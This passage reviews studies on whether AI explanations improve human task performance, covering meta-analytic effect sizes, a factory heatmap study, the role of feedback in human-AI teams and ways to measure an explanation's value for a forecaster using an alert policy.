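In larger reviews, the average benefit of adding an explanation is close to zero. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. People who received an AI's advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that gain came from the advice, because they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.01 to 0.16. A gain of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

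Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The studies covered classification tasks, and most explanations highlighted parts of the input, showed similar examples or described what would change the result, so they are only indirect evidence about written justifications for a policy's actions. But if written reasons help about as much, the improvement in human decisions could make up for only a very small loss in the policy's performance.

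Results vary widely around the average. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers used an AI system in a real manufacturing task, and some also saw heatmaps of which parts of an image had influenced its output. Their median error rate was one-fifth that of workers who saw only the output. A worker can check a heatmap by looking at the marked spot to see whether anything is wrong there. A written explanation is harder to check unless it refers to something equally visible.

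Feedback may matter as well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies and looked at whether people got feedback, meaning they found out the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, the combination was 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.3 better, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

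These figures compare the team with the better of the person and the AI, not with the same team without explanations, so they don't show that the explanations caused the losses. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 of the 370 results involved both feedback and explanations. But the idea is plausible, because a forecaster who never learns which alerts prevented hospitalizations can't discover that the policy's most convincing reasons accompany its worst decisions.

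An explanation also has to tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little that readers didn't already know. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps. A forecaster who can already see a heat index of 107 °F gains little from a sentence that repeats it, but might decide better after reading that only two alerts remain and the policy predicts a hotter week.
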